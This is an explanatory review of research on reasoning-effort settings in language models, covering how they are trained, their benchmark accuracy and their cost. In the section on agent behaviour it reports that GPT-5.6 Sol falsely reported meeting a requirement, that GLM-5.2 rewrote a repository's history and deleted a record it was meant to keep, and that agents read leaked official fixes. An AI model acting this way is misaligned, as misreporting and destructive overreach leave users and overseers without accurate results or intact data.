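### Matching the method to the difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, let a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, write a fixed number of answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The model could write the answers separately, or write one and keep revising it. Their baseline was best-of-N, in which a model writes N separate answers and a second model, trained to score solutions, picks one.

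Prompting alone did not make the model good at revising, so the researchers trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. These sequences included no examples of keeping an answer that was already right, and the trained model changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. To reduce the effect of these errors, the researchers chose the final answer from all the answers the model gave in a sequence instead of taking the last one.

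They then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. With 128 answers per problem, revising a single answer worked best on easy problems, but several fresh starts, each followed by revisions, worked best on harder ones. This is probably because a first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track, while a hard problem may need a different approach.

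The benefit of searching step by step, keeping only the highest-scoring partial solutions, also depended on difficulty. The search helped on fairly hard problems, but on easy ones accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because the search selected partial solutions that the scoring model had overrated. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

Using the best method for each difficulty level, the model could match or beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example with 64 answers instead of 256. The paper's summary says the approach is more than four times as efficient, while its discussion says two to four times. None of these figures includes the 2,048 attempts used to measure each problem's difficulty, which is eight times as many as the 256 answers. Difficulty could also be estimated with the scoring model, without knowing the correct answers,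 but this still took 2,048 attempts per problem.

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a small model that thinks longer can beat a model about 14 times its size that answers once. For a fair comparison, the two must use the same total computation, including training. The small model is cheaper to train, so it can use the savings on its answers. If the large model is M times the size, and R is the number of tokens a model writes in use divided by the number it read in training, the small model can multiply its computation per answer by

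M + 3(M − 1)/R

The table works this out for M = 14 and the three values of R in the paper.

| Tokens written in use per training token (R) | Extra computation for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Making a model small therefore has much less benefit if people use it heavily. The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems and when R was low, while the large one did better on the hardest problems and when R was high. Longer thinking could substitute for a larger model only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

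### How models learn effort settings

Developers now let users partly control how much a model thinks by choosing an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes, each with five or six settings. Companies give their settings similar names but use different methods to implement them. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) summarise what five developers have disclosed.

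| Model | Source of the effort settings |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Training to follow effort words in the prompt |
| Qwen3 | A program that interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from specialist models trained with different length penalties and context windows |
| Kimi K3 | RL that penalises attempts for exceeding a token budget set for each problem |
| Inkling | RL with an effort value and a cost for every token |

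The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.0001. Another 1,000 tokens then subtract 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. A larger penalty teaches the model to stop sooner.

DeepSeek-V4 offers separate modes called Non-Think, High and Max (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A later model from the same company learned a range of settings from a single varying penalty (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The prompt states an effort number, and during RL the penalty per token shrinks exponentially as this number rises. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the line from the prompt, which sets the effort to 75 on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher values mean more thorough reasoning.

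The exponential form makes the effort number easier to use. Suppose the benefit of one more token halves with every 1,000 tokens the model writes, and the penalty per token halves with every ten points of effort. The model does best to stop once the benefit of another token no longer exceeds the penalty, so ten more points of effort always add 1,000 tokens. The number makes the model tend to write more or less, but it isn't a strict limit.

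Shortening a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,100 tokens per trace before RL and scored 60.4% on decisions that require calculation. RL with a 512-token budget roughly halved its reasoning length but cut accuracy to 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of the traces reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished. A 2,048-token budget raised accuracy by 2.5 points on problems where the model had previously written fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on problems where it had written at least 2,048.

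*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes a way to discourage only wasteful reasoning. The model solves several problems in a row under one shared token budget and earns a reward for each right answer. If four problems share 8,000 tokens and the model needs only 6,000, it can use another 500 on one of them without lowering its reward. Extra tokens reduce the reward only when they leave too few to solve another problem, whereas a per-token penalty would reduce it in either case.

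These methods all adjust a model's average behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that such training does not guarantee that a model that solves a task at one setting will also solve it at a higher one.

### Tasks gained and lost

To find out how often models fail tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort, Sun and colleagues tested eight models at every effort setting they could afford. They used 30 AIME 2026 problems with ten attempts each, and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions with four attempts each. They also used 89 command-line agent tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software agent tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, running each task once at each setting.

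On AIME and GPQA, higher effort nearly always helped. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high on AIME, and from 81.8% to 90.0% on GPQA. Results on Terminal-Bench were less consistent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "Top" means extra-high for the first four models and max for the others.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Top |
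|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |

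GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved at high. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

Some losses would happen even if the setting made no difference. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, two runs at the same setting will give different results half the time. If each of the 13 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol's result changed was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. The drop from 76 to 73 is therefore no evidence that extra-high effort is worse.

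The researchers therefore looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with published records of four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra-high. But chance can cause losses under this stricter rule too. A task with a 20% chance of success on each run has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs, so it has a 24% chance of being solved at one setting and lost at the next.

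Sun and colleagues conclude that reversals occurred at about the rate chance would produce, and they do not claim that higher effort makes particular tasks harder. But a user who runs a task only once could still pay for a higher setting and fail where a cheaper run would have succeeded.

The scoring rules may also have worked against high effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successful run counted as a failure if it cost more than $5. Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits, which the researchers kept the same at every effort setting.

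### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is stronger. For each model, Sun and colleagues selected the tasks it had solved at every effort setting, where higher effort could not improve the result. On those tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. On DeepSWE, average cost rose with each increase in effort for all five models.

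Longer reasoning explains only part of the increase in cost. An agent also rereads the history of its work each time it calls the model, so its costs grow faster than the number of calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on these SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from about 15 calls to 28. If every call adds the same amount of text, the agent reads 120 such amounts over 15 calls and 406 over 28, or 3.4 times as many. The measured charge for reading text rose by a factor of 3.5.

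Switching reasoning off can also cost more. On tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much because it took more steps to reach the same result.

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with a code history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings, so its whole gain from effort may have come from reading the fix more often. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Inkling still gained 16 to 30 points under these conditions, though a single task changes the score by more than two points.

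Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 itself solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The additional checks did not change the result in either group.

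An agent's own checks can also miss what the user needs. When designing DNA sequences at its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the grading program's check of that requirement. Its run at low effort passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. At its highest setting, it checked more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

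### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If no single setting suits every task, the model might choose a setting for each one. Sun and colleagues showed models a task description and asked them to pick the lowest setting that would be enough. The models' choices did not consistently do better than settings assigned at random.

A simple alternative uses the result of a first attempt:

1. The model tries the task at its lowest reasoning setting.
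2. A reliable check, such as a set of tests, decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it failed, the model starts again from scratch at its highest setting.

This rule never solves fewer tasks than the highest setting alone, because it keeps every success from the first attempt and repeats only the failures. The uncertain part is the cost. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

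cost at low + (1 − p) × cost at high

Suppose a low-effort attempt costs $0.30 and a high-effort one costs $1.00. If low effort solves 60% of tasks, trying it first and retrying only the failures at high effort costs $0.70 per task on average, which is less than always using high effort. If low effort solves only 25%, the average rises to $1.05. These figures assume that the failed tasks cost the usual $1.00 at high effort, but they are often harder and more expensive.

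Compared with always using the highest setting, the rule reduced the typical model's cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate for all eight models but lowered the cost for only four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of the tasks instead of 83.0% and cost 17.4% less, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more.

However, the rule allows two attempts, while the highest setting alone got only one. The researchers used the DeepSWE records to calculate how different pairs of attempts would have performed if the second was made only when the first failed. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task. For GLM-5.2, the lower setting is "high" and the top setting is "max".

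| Model | Two at the lower setting | Lower, then top | Two at the top setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

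Two attempts at the top setting solved the most tasks for every model, but also cost the most. Escalation therefore saves money when a task can be repeated, but doesn't give the best possible result. It can also save time. Valuing a user's waiting time at the average US wage raised GPT-5.6 Terra's saving on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%, assuming the user does nothing else while waiting.

These calculations used the benchmark's own grades as the check, and most users don't have one that reliable. Suppose low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the user's check accepts one wrong answer in ten. Four of the 40 failures then pass, and the model never retries those tasks. A check that rejects right answers wastes money on retries. Without any check, the user can't tell which tasks to retry at higher effort.

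### Where more effort helps

Other benchmarks show large gains from effort. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food delivery company in New York and gave agents 210 tasks using the company's data, such as forecasting costs or banning fraudulent accounts. Each agent ran each task once at each effort setting. The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the 14 models.

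| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high or max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
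| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models with several settings improved at each higher setting, and the four at the top of the table gained between 18 and 32 points overall. These gains are much too large to be chance. The small drops for the other models are within the margin of error. Some models may also have run out of context or turns. All 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, and 43 of the 56 runs that reached the 500-turn limit came from Muse Spark 1.3.

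In one task that helps explain the gains, the agent had to work out which customers were members when the company sent them an offer. Contract dates give almost the right answer, but members who miss a payment lose their benefits after seven days, while their contracts stay open for weeks. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved the task, and only at extra-high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, found 1,057 orders on which supposed members had received no benefit, and started over.

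Here the extra effort went into comparing a guess with the data, but the agent must also draw the right conclusion from the comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at high effort, found a similar conflict between its rule and the data but replaced the rule with another wrong one. In a different task, GPT-6 Astra, at extra-high effort, carefully planned cuts to couriers' bonuses but misjudged what the bonuses were for and scored zero.

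More effort can also help one model and hurt another on the same test. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models seven pictures of the inside of a physical apparatus and asked them to name, in order, the six operations that had been applied from outside. On 200 questions, raising effort from low to high increased GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

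At higher effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about an apparatus with pendulums, but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about one where stress changes the colours of a material. Each apparatus had only ten questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model notices more details at higher effort but may misinterpret them. That would resemble the inverse scaling that irrelevant details caused in simple counting questions.

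How much extra thinking helps also depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 questions about finding the best explanation for a set of facts. It scored 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, its score rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while the easiest third showed no such gain. The gain was largest where the model had room to improve but still succeeded fairly often.

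The highest effort setting often adds little to the one below it. *SketchVLM* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on four tasks with pictures and recommends high effort for all of them. On one task, the model scored 86.0% at low effort, 94.0% at high and 91.8% at max, and max cost nearly twice as much as high. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also found that raising Kimi K3's effort did not always raise its success rate. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench, which peak at 44.4% at extra-high effort and drop to 43.3% at max, though the difference may be noise.

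### Effort and time in the newest models

A time limit can cancel the benefit of effort. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) gave agents neural networks with two or three hidden faults and 25 minutes to repair them. An agent's score is the share of the lost performance it restores. They tested seven models at several settings on nine of the 42 problems, usually with two attempts per problem. The table shows the average scores in per cent.

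| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 | 23 | 29 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17 | 17 | 26 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33 | 37 | 31 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32 | 20 | 22 | – |

More thinking effort does not consistently raise or lower scores across the models, and the differences between effort settings are often no larger than the variation between rounds at the same setting. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 18% in one round at medium effort and 28% in another. When the researchers repeated the comparison for Gemini 4 Neon on all 42 problems, medium effort again did better than extra-high, scoring 37% against 28%. Under a fixed time limit, an agent that thinks longer before each step has less time for later steps.

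Claude Sonnet 5.5 probably improved at higher effort settings because it worked longer. It stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at low and medium effort, and after 15 to 18 minutes at the higher settings. Raising the effort setting can therefore partly correct a model that tends to stop with time left.

Giving the models more time helped far more than raising their effort setting. The researchers gave three models 5, 25 or 120 minutes on the nine problems at extra-high effort.

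| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

The two-hour attempts also allowed 1,000 test runs of the faulty network instead of 50. The higher limit probably mattered little for Gemini 4 Neon, which typically used 93 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 typically used 303, so some of its gain may come from the additional tests. The Claude model stopped on its own after a median of 78 minutes.

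Faro and colleagues ran the strongest recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, only at their highest effort. In 25 minutes, GPT-6.2 Astra restored 80% of the lost performance across all 42 problems, and Claude Fable 5.2 restored 33%. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote about 37,000 tokens per attempt, the fewest of the 19 models tested. Gemini 4 Hydrogen wrote the most, about 216,000, and restored 29%.
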